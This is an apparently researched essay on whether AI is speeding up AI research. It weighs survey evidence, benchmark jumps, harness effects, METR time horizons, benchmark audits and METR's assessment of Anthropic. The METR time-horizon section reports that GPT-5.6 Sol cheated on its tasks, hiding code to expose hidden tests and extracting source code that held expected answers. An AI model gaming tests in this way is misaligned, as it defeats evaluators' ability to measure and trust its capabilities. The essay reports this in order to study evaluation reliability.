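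People's answers also depend on how a company asks. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, examines an internal survey that Anthropic used for a safety decision. The company wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy, so the company relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees.

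The lowest probability participants could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% gave the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. The survey opened with a statement that it was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five people initially gave answers other than the lowest. Anthropic questioned those five further and reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question, and METR called this a miscount in its original review.

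METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. It drew that conclusion partly from its own tests and from the months in which the public had used the model without anyone credibly reporting such automation, and it judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate by itself. (Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, and METR says that it removed nothing.)

The features METR criticised would tend to make employees understate what the model could do. But in a prospectus, Anthropic has a reason to make Claude look as useful as possible, since it sells Claude Code to other businesses. Readers therefore can't correct for Anthropic's interests by reducing all of its figures by a fixed amount.

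### One figure and two likelihood ratios

Suppose Ruth and Carl both accept the eightfold figure as accurate, and each starts with a probability of 0.3 for self-acceleration. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| | Carl | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an eightfold rise if A holds | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Probability of an eightfold rise if B holds | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 1.5 |
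| Posterior for A | 0.81 | 0.39 |

Carl thinks a company would hardly ever produce eight times as much code unless AI were also speeding up its research. Ruth thinks this could easily happen anyway, because agents make code so easy to produce. She considers the rise more probable under A than Carl does, but it changes her view less than his because she also considers it fairly probable under B.

Measuring the rise more precisely would not resolve their disagreement. If an auditor confirmed that the factor was 8.0 rather than 7.6 or 8.4, Carl's ratio would still be about 10 and Ruth's about 1.5, because neither of them doubts the number. An audit would help only someone who suspected that Anthropic had miscounted.

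More figures of the same kind would help little, for the same reason that repeated reports from one developer helped little in the example of the candid or promotional company. If code being easy to produce explains an eightfold rise, it can also explain the next rise. Ruth would be wrong to multiply her odds by 1.5 for each quarter's figure, as if each were independent evidence.

Evidence about the code itself could change both their minds. Suppose that Carl and Ruth each divide their probabilities according to whether the extra code is mostly useful or mostly padding:

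| | Carl, if A | Carl, if B | Ruth, if A | Ruth, if B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eightfold rise, mostly useful code | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Eightfold rise, mostly padding | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.35 |

If an auditor with access to the codebase found that the code was mostly useful, Carl's probability for A would be 0.91 and Ruth's 0.72. If the auditor found that it was mostly padding, Carl's would be 0.42 and Ruth's 0.27. The gap between them would shrink from 0.42 to 0.19 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. Benoît and Dubra recommend this kind of evidence on a side question. Kwa similarly argues that AI companies need data that go beyond line counts and connect code with research output.

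Anthropic has such data, but it has commercial and safety reasons not to publish all of it. During 2026 it gave METR access to internal records to investigate how fast its development is moving, and METR published its findings in November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who responded that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that Anthropic's many redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. The company had decided that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would show its competitors how to go faster.

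## Jumps in benchmark scores

Outsiders can't count the lines of code that Anthropic's engineers write, but they can test any model a company has released. Benchmark scores therefore require less trust in the developer than productivity figures do. On one set of puzzle games, three successive OpenAI models scored 0.4%, 7.8% and 62.7%. Ruth and Carl both accept these scores, but they still have to judge how much more likely such a jump is if AI is speeding up its own development than if it isn't.

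If AI is speeding up its own development, each generation of models helps researchers build the next one sooner. A jump in benchmark scores should then be the start of a faster trend that continues. But a jump can also have causes unrelated to AI's help, such as a change of *harness*, the software that passes tasks to a model and determines what it can see and remember.

| Cause of a jump | Does the model itself improve? | What else one might see |
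|---|---|---|
| AI's help with research | Yes | Faster gains that continue from one model to the next |
| More computing power | Yes | A larger and more expensive model, and slower gains once spending stops growing as fast |
| Training aimed at the test | On tasks like those in the test | Smaller gains on other kinds of task |
| Leaked problems | No | Models that can recite the solutions |
| A changed harness | No | One model with two scores |
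| Faulty tasks | No | Passes for incomplete work, or a sudden rise when someone repairs the test |

Several of these causes can act at once, and none of them rules out self-acceleration. So Ruth and Carl have to ask whether the model really improved and, if it did, whether AI's help was the reason.

### One model with two scores

The puzzle games are from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made by ARC Prize. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and goal of each game. People can solve all of the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

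In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% through the adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result.

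OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

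OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra's score as 99.9%. Many people then compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's launch coverage did the same, as its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges. The next table compares the two models in three ways. The comparison in its last row is rough because Sol played the public games and Astra played the semi-private ones.

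| Comparison | Sol | Astra | Rise in points | Astra's score divided by Sol's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different harnesses | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92 | 12.8 |
| Standard harness for both | 7.8% | 62.7% | 55 | 8.0 |
| Reasoning kept for both | 38.3% | 99.9% | 62 | 2.6 |

Astra is far ahead in every row, so the harness didn't create the jump. The size of the jump is harder to state, because keeping the reasoning makes it slightly larger in points but much smaller as a ratio, and because a score of 99.9% is too close to the maximum to show how much better a model is. A benchmark can show which of two models is better without showing by how much, and the argument about self-acceleration is about the size of the improvement.

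People can still clear up this disagreement, because ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them, so readers can compare scores from the same harness. The Standard harness is better for following progress over time because it is the same for every company. The adapter is closer to how OpenAI's staff would use a model in their research, since OpenAI uses the same two settings in its own products.

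Ruth can still object that puzzle games have little to do with building AI. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" but points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike the real world. ARC Prize is still exploring how a benchmark could evaluate AI that improves itself.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR's time horizon is more relevant to this question, because its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR records how long skilled people take to do each task and fits a curve to a model's success rate against that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

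In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

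The result depends on how one treats those attempts. METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 141 days earlier. The last column gives how fast horizons would have to grow to get from 12 hours to each figure for Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Implied growth since Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | None |
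| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Doubling about every 55 days |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – | Doubling in about 31 days or less |

So a single set of test runs is compatible with both a standstill and an explosive acceleration. If cheating counts as failure, Sol is about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Even then, the interval is too wide to show a slowdown, because a steady doubling every four months would have raised the figure from 12 hours to about 27, well inside the interval of 5 to 40.

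None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. To find out whether Sol can solve the tasks honestly, METR would have to close the loopholes and run them again.

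METR considers none of the figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, partly because of other scores that OpenAI shared and partly because of the long-term trend. Using the trend as prior knowledge was sensible, but it means Ruth can't use METR's conclusion as new evidence that the trend is holding.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR was using. The longest of those tasks was about 30 hours, so a horizon of 270 hours extends the curve to tasks about nine times as long as any in the test.

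The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks would have seemed to speed up even if they were improving at a constant rate.

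In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

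Carl can point to the continuing exponential as a sign that the earlier growth was real. Ruth can reply that choosing what to research takes judgement, so the tasks where models are improving fastest may not be the ones that limit AI research.

### Learning that a test is faulty

Observers sometimes find out years later that a test didn't measure what they thought. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and its fix passes if it satisfies tests the model can't see. OpenAI published this version in August 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed the unsuitable ones, and it became a standard measure of progress.

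The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. This small gain became harder to count as evidence against self-acceleration in February, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the benchmark. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

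That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, so the best models' scores may have risen more slowly because they were near that limit.

The audit also found an error that would make scores too high. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, so they must have seen these in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required but the problem description left out.

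A model that scored 80.9% could therefore have solved 97% of the sound problems, if it solved none of the faulty ones. If it passed 31 faulty problems using leaked information, it solved only 89% of the sound ones.

The audit changed the likelihood ratio of every earlier score, although the scores stayed the same. Ruth and Carl had been using the scores to learn about AI while still learning how reliable the scores were. They can account for this only if they had given faulty tests some probability from the start. Even if both accept the audit, they may disagree about how many other benchmarks have the same faults.

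OpenAI recommended that developers use a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, far faster than on the older test. However, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its automated review found 200 broken tasks, and its engineers found 249. This time the faults included tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. The first audit was likely to miss such faults because it covered only problems that o3 often failed.

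Even if 30% of the tasks are broken, they can't account for the whole jump. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. In the worst case, it passed all of them and solved 72% of the sound tasks. The model that scored 23.3% can't have solved more than 33% of the sound tasks. Coding ability on these tasks therefore more than doubled even in the worst case, unless leaked solutions helped with the sound tasks too. OpenAI found some leaks in SWE-Bench Pro, but they were rarer and less serious.

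### Fitting a curve to the scores

Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) combines dozens of benchmarks, which reduces the influence of any one faulty test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) uses the index to examine whether progress has sped up. It also examines METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

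Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. They were a single straight line, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line that could bend once, and five smoothly accelerating curves. The most extreme of these, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date. (Reasoning models are those that work through a problem at length before answering.)

To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to only the early data, predicted later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It ranked the curves by their typical error on scores up to six months ahead, smallest first. It also prepared the data in four ways and checked whether the ranking changed when it dropped a single observation or a tenth of the data.

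The pair of lines predicted scores best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. This could mean that progress did not accelerate, or Epoch AI may have missed an acceleration because it had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models. WeirdML also gives models just five attempts and no tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for those conditions.

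These results make a recent acceleration very probable, but they are weak evidence for self-acceleration. Developers began relying heavily on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at about the same time as they began using more computing power for each answer, and Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these changes. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and those subjects dominate the three measures that sped up. Ruth and Carl can both explain this acceleration with a new way of training.

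Several accelerating curves also predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines, and Epoch AI says it can't pin down a precise growth rate. This is unsurprising, because steady and accelerating growth look similar over such short periods. Suppose one index rises by a steady 15 points a year, while another starts at the same pace but speeds up by 20% a year. They will have gained 7.5 and 7.9 points after six months, and 45 and 60 points after three years. Someone who fears runaway progress and someone who expects steady progress can therefore agree about every score so far and still make very different predictions for 2029.

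### A new acceleration in 2026, or one step

The current dispute is whether progress sped up again in 2026, beyond the speedup that Epoch AI had already found. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6, and Benjamin Todd then considered the question in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index (AECI), Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months.

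Todd listed four possible explanations. The result might be a fluke or Anthropic catching up after lagging behind. Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power, which would bring future progress forward but couldn't continue at that rate. Models might have learned general skills that make long tasks much easier. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast. Todd considered a fluke, catching up or extra computing power the most plausible, because the best estimates of AI's help were too small to explain the jump.

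On Epoch AI's index, outside estimates put Mythos roughly on the existing trend. A commenter on Todd's article pointed out that this result and the "six months in two" figure came from the same Anthropic scores. Someone had converted those scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. So Mythos was ahead of Anthropic's own trend but in line with the trend for all companies.

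Catching up can produce this pattern. Suppose the best models improve by 15 points a year and one company has been improving at the same rate, 5 points behind. If it catches up in six months, it gains 12.5 points, a pace of 25 a year. Its progress has sped up by two thirds, while progress at the frontier hasn't changed. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much AI contributed.

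The choice of date matters as much as the choice of models. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of four months for models released in 2024 and 2025 (8 times a year), and three months for 2025 alone (16 times a year). The same 2026 result can therefore be a slowdown compared with one of these rates and an acceleration compared with another.

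A single jump in an otherwise steady trend has a similar effect. Suppose an index rises steadily by 15 points a year, plus one jump of 5 points on 1 April 2026. The table shows the index's average pace up to 1 October 2026, depending on when the observer thinks a new period began.

| Start of the new period | Points gained by 1 October 2026 | Pace per year | Compared with the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
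| 1 October 2025 | 20 | 20 | 1.33 times |
| 1 January 2026 | 16.25 | 21.7 | 1.44 times |
| 31 March 2026 | 12.5 | 25 | 1.67 times |
| 2 April 2026 | 7.5 | 15 | No change |

An observer who looks at the scores before picking a date will tend to pick one that makes the change look large. Suppose nothing changed and she tests ten dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, she would have a 40% chance of finding at least one "break". The tests share most of their data, so the actual chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

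Recent figures can support either side. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI gives a rate of 14 points a year since late 2024. By November 2026, the difference adds up to about 3 points, which a single good model could account for.

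In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that public models alone can look like a single jump at Mythos, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that reading. METR estimates that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

Whether a model beats the trend can also depend on the success rate required. Todd found Opus 4.6 slightly above METR's trend at a 50% success rate, and on the trend or just below it at 80%. Naam looks at work inside the companies, where models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from the capabilities index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

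Yet iXBT reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Both can be true if models are improving quickly on long tasks, which they still often fail, while their reliability on short tasks improves slowly. OpenAI warns that its staff may also have changed which tasks they give the agents, so even data from real work may not cover the same tasks over time.

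### What more scores could settle

More scores of the same kind could show whether 2026 brought a single step or a faster trend. In the example of the extra 5 points, the pace measured from October 2025 is 1.33 times the old one after a year, 1.17 times after two years and 1.11 times after three. If the pace had risen to 20 points a year, the ratio would stay at 1.33. More scores would also average out flukes and show whether Anthropic keeps gaining on its old trend after it has caught up. Ruth and Carl could come to agree on all of this if the testers keep the harness fixed and the tasks are long enough to challenge the newest models.

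Scores alone couldn't show Ruth and Carl why the trend was faster. A company that greatly increases its spending and a company whose models do much of the research could produce the same line on a chart. Ruth may think that companies could easily get a lasting acceleration by spending more, and Carl may think they couldn't. As with the eightfold rise in code, measuring the slope more precisely would not resolve that disagreement. If the slope is far from what one of them expected, thick tails could also lead that person to doubt the index more than their view of the state.

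More scores on tasks that a computer can check also wouldn't show how far the gains extend to choosing research questions, whether to count Sol's cheating as failure, or which of today's benchmarks will fail an audit next year. Testers can work on those problems with new kinds of task, repeated runs and audits. But to find the cause of a faster trend, Ruth and Carl would need to know how much computing power and human work went into each model, and how long the same work would have taken without AI.

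## Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research

Outsiders rarely learn how much computing power and human work went into a model, but METR did for Anthropic's models. Its staff examined internal records at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help probably accounts for most of the speedup. Ruth could accept the first conclusion and reject the second.

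### Uplift, acceleration and AI's contribution

Uplift and the acceleration factor can differ. If researchers set up experiments three times as fast but wait as long as before for computers to run them, their uplift on the setup work is 3, while the company's acceleration factor may be barely above 1. If a company doubles its staff and its computers, its models may improve much faster with no uplift.

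State A concerns a third quantity, *AI's contribution*, which is the company's current rate of progress divided by the rate it would reach today without AI. Nobody can measure it directly, because Anthropic has no identical counterpart working without Claude.

The largest estimates come from Anthropic's own staff. In October, they voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls on how much the best model available inside the company sped up their own work. The average answer was about 12 times, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) notes that this is double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

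METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two reasons: people put little effort into their answers, and speeding up one person's work is not the same as speeding up a company. The developers in METR's 2025 trial had also believed that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Kwa converted uplift into pace using Greenblatt's formula, by which an uplift of 12 would multiply the pace by 3.9. METR's own estimate of the whole acceleration is about half that. The polls also do little to distinguish A from B, since people whose agents write nearly all their code would probably feel much faster in either state.

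Part of the trouble is that "uplift" has a strict meaning and a loose one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict one, called serial labor acceleration. An uplift of 4 means that Anthropic would do equally well if it gave up AI entirely and its technical staff got four hours of work done in every hour, including their meetings, thinking and writing. The paper considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models help that much. Someone who finishes a coding task in a twelfth of the time can honestly vote for 12 in a poll and still have a strict uplift well below 4, because the rest of their work goes no faster.

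### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave the team benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and spending on AI agents, and its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the company. In thezvi's extracts from the report, METR also lists documents about research that AI had done autonomously and historical data on how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms used computing power.

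Anthropic withheld information in a few cases, and the interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics. METR worked from records and conversations and did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

METR had reason at the outset to doubt that it would find much acceleration, because each improvement usually takes more research than the last and progress has depended on ever more computing power. It therefore expected that a clear acceleration would require a remarkable increase in some other input. This makes its conclusion somewhat more persuasive than the same conclusion from people who had expected it.

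### A trend that became 1.9 times as steep

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The data include three recent models that Anthropic has not released, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. METR used the day when most of Anthropic's employees first got access to a model to place released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

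The estimate rose when these later models were included, whereas it would have fallen if Mythos had been a one-time jump. Anthropic's system card (its published safety and performance document) for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models. This favours a lasting change, although the evidence comes from a few models that one company built within several months.

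The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost nothing had changed, to 2.9. Most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also depends on which companies are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an anonymous summary, METR gets a factor of 1.9 for Anthropic but 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case the 1.9 may exaggerate how much the company has sped up. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than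 its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are a poor guide to how fast Anthropic is improving.

METR gives three reasons why its factor of 1.9 might be an overestimate. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, which is the ratio's denominator, may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate was 25% higher than the one METR measured, the factor would fall to 1.52. AECI also concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. On the other hand, the factor might be too low, because some growth rates have recently risen further, more automation may still be on its way, and AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

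METR's overall judgement draws on this measurement and on evidence it could not publish. Most of the staff who worked on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

### How METR arrived at 80%

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. The part of its reasoning that it could publish mostly rules out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses far more computing power than it used to, but it was already adding more every year, and steady growth in an input can explain only steady progress.

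80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors) describes METR's reasoning about the acceleration that began in late 2025. A hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but could not explain why it has lasted. METR therefore thinks that causes other than AI played a large role at the start, and that AI's share has grown since.

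The argument about persistence relies on research getting harder as it advances, so that a one-time boost wears off, and it matters how fast that happens. Suppose a hiring spree suddenly raises a company's research effort to 1.9 times its previous path and keeps it there. If research becomes twice as hard with each year's worth of progress at the old rate, the company's pace of progress jumps to 1.9 times the old one, then falls to 1.3 times after a year and 1.1 times after two. If research becomes twice as hard only with every two years' worth of progress, the pace is still 1.5 times the old one after a year. Carl can reasonably say that a one-time boost should have faded by October 2026, and Ruth can reply that a year is too short to tell.

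Anthropic's staff also had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Ruling out a rival explanation doesn't have to bring two people closer together. Suppose both accept that progress has sped up and give these probabilities to its main cause:

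| Main cause | Carl before | Ruth before | Carl, with compute ruled out | Ruth, with compute ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's help | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| Faster growth in training compute | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Hiring, data or new methods | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.5 |

METR's finding about compute makes both Ruth and Carl more confident that AI is the main cause. But the gap between their confidence levels grows from 0.3 to 0.36, because Ruth also took a second rival explanation seriously and Carl hardly did. To persuade Ruth, METR would have to publish what it knows about hiring, data and methods.

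### The same 1.9 with different causes

The 80% matters more than the 1.9. In the simplest reading of such a share, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. Let g be the acceleration factor and s the share of the extra progress that is due to AI. Then

rate without AI = 1 + (1 − s) × (g − 1)

in units of the old rate. With s = 0.8, Anthropic would be improving at 1.18 times its old rate without AI. With s = 0.2, the figure would be 1.72. In both cases AECI rises 1.9 times as fast as before, so no amount of further precision about the 1.9 can tell them apart.

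AI's contribution is g divided by the rate without AI. The table covers METR's central measurement and both ends of the range that would not surprise METR.

| AI's share of the extra progress | Acceleration 1.3 | Acceleration 1.9 | Acceleration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.23 | 1.61 | 2.14 |
| 50% | 1.13 | 1.31 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.15 |

If AI's share is 20%, its contribution is only 1.15 even if Anthropic's progress has tripled in speed. If the share is 80%, an acceleration of 1.3 is enough for a contribution of 1.23. At least for state A, AI's share therefore matters more than whether progress has doubled.

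One could also define the share on a logarithmic scale, which suits causes that multiply one another. The rate without AI is then 1.9 raised to the power 0.2, or 1.14, and AI's contribution is a factor of 1.67 instead of 1.61. The choice of definition matters little compared with the uncertainty about the 80%.

All these figures assume that the old rate involved no help from AI, which isn't quite true. Anthropic's engineers had coding agents from February 2025, well before the trend changed. If AI was already raising the pace by 10%, its contribution in the 80% case would now be 1.77, because the baseline would have to exclude that earlier help. METR's trial suggests that the tools of early 2025 helped less than people thought, so the correction is probably small.

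Whether state A holds also depends on how much speedup counts as *material*, which Ruth and Carl have not yet discussed. If they set the threshold at a contribution of 1.25, then with an acceleration of 1.9, state A requires AI's share to be at least 42%. If they set it at 1.1, a share of 20% is enough. Two people could agree on every number in the table and still seem to disagree about A because they define "material" differently, which they could quickly resolve by agreeing on a threshold.

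In Greenblatt's formula, the contribution of 1.61 corresponds to an uplift of about 2.4 if the share is 80%, but only 1.2 if it is 20%. The higher figure is close to the 2.5 that Kwa derived from Anthropic's line counts, so his estimate gives some independent support to the 80% share. That support depends on his assumptions about the value of the code, so it gives no reason to favor the higher share to someone who thinks much of the code is padding.

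### What Anthropic says about the factor of 2

METR's figures and Anthropic's August statement about its research speed could both be right, because METR's acceleration factor includes extra progress from all sources, while Anthropic described only AI's contribution. Benzinga (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its research was significantly faster because of AI, but not twice as fast as it would be without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra progress, METR's measurement implies that AI made research 1.61 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The acceleration factor would have to reach about 2.7 before AI's contribution was 2.

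Anthropic has since made several statements about how close it is to a doubling:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report, public version | Significantly faster with AI, but not by a factor of 2 |
| August | Risk report, private version | Central estimate just below 2, and a higher figure plausible |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | A speedup of at least 1.5 |
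| Early November | First amended prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" its threshold for acceleration |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended prospectus | The company has met the threshold, judging by the models it expects |

The public version of the August report gave the factor as "less than two", so readers could not tell whether it was 1.2 or 1.97. METR worked out from the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators pointed to 1.97, and thought that readers would have learned more from "roughly two". Anthropic thought that its private central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that a factor above 2 was plausible. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR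 judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

The threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing dangerous models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

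Each condition leaves room for argument. The comparison is with the *fastest* sustained rate, whereas METR compared the present with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's best sustained stretch was 1.2 times as fast as that period's average, METR's 1.9 falls to 1.58. The words "or expect" make the condition easier to meet, since a company can meet it before anything has doubled. Plausible is also a much lower standard than probable, so someone who gives AI a 30% chance of being the main cause could still call it a plausible one.

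Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

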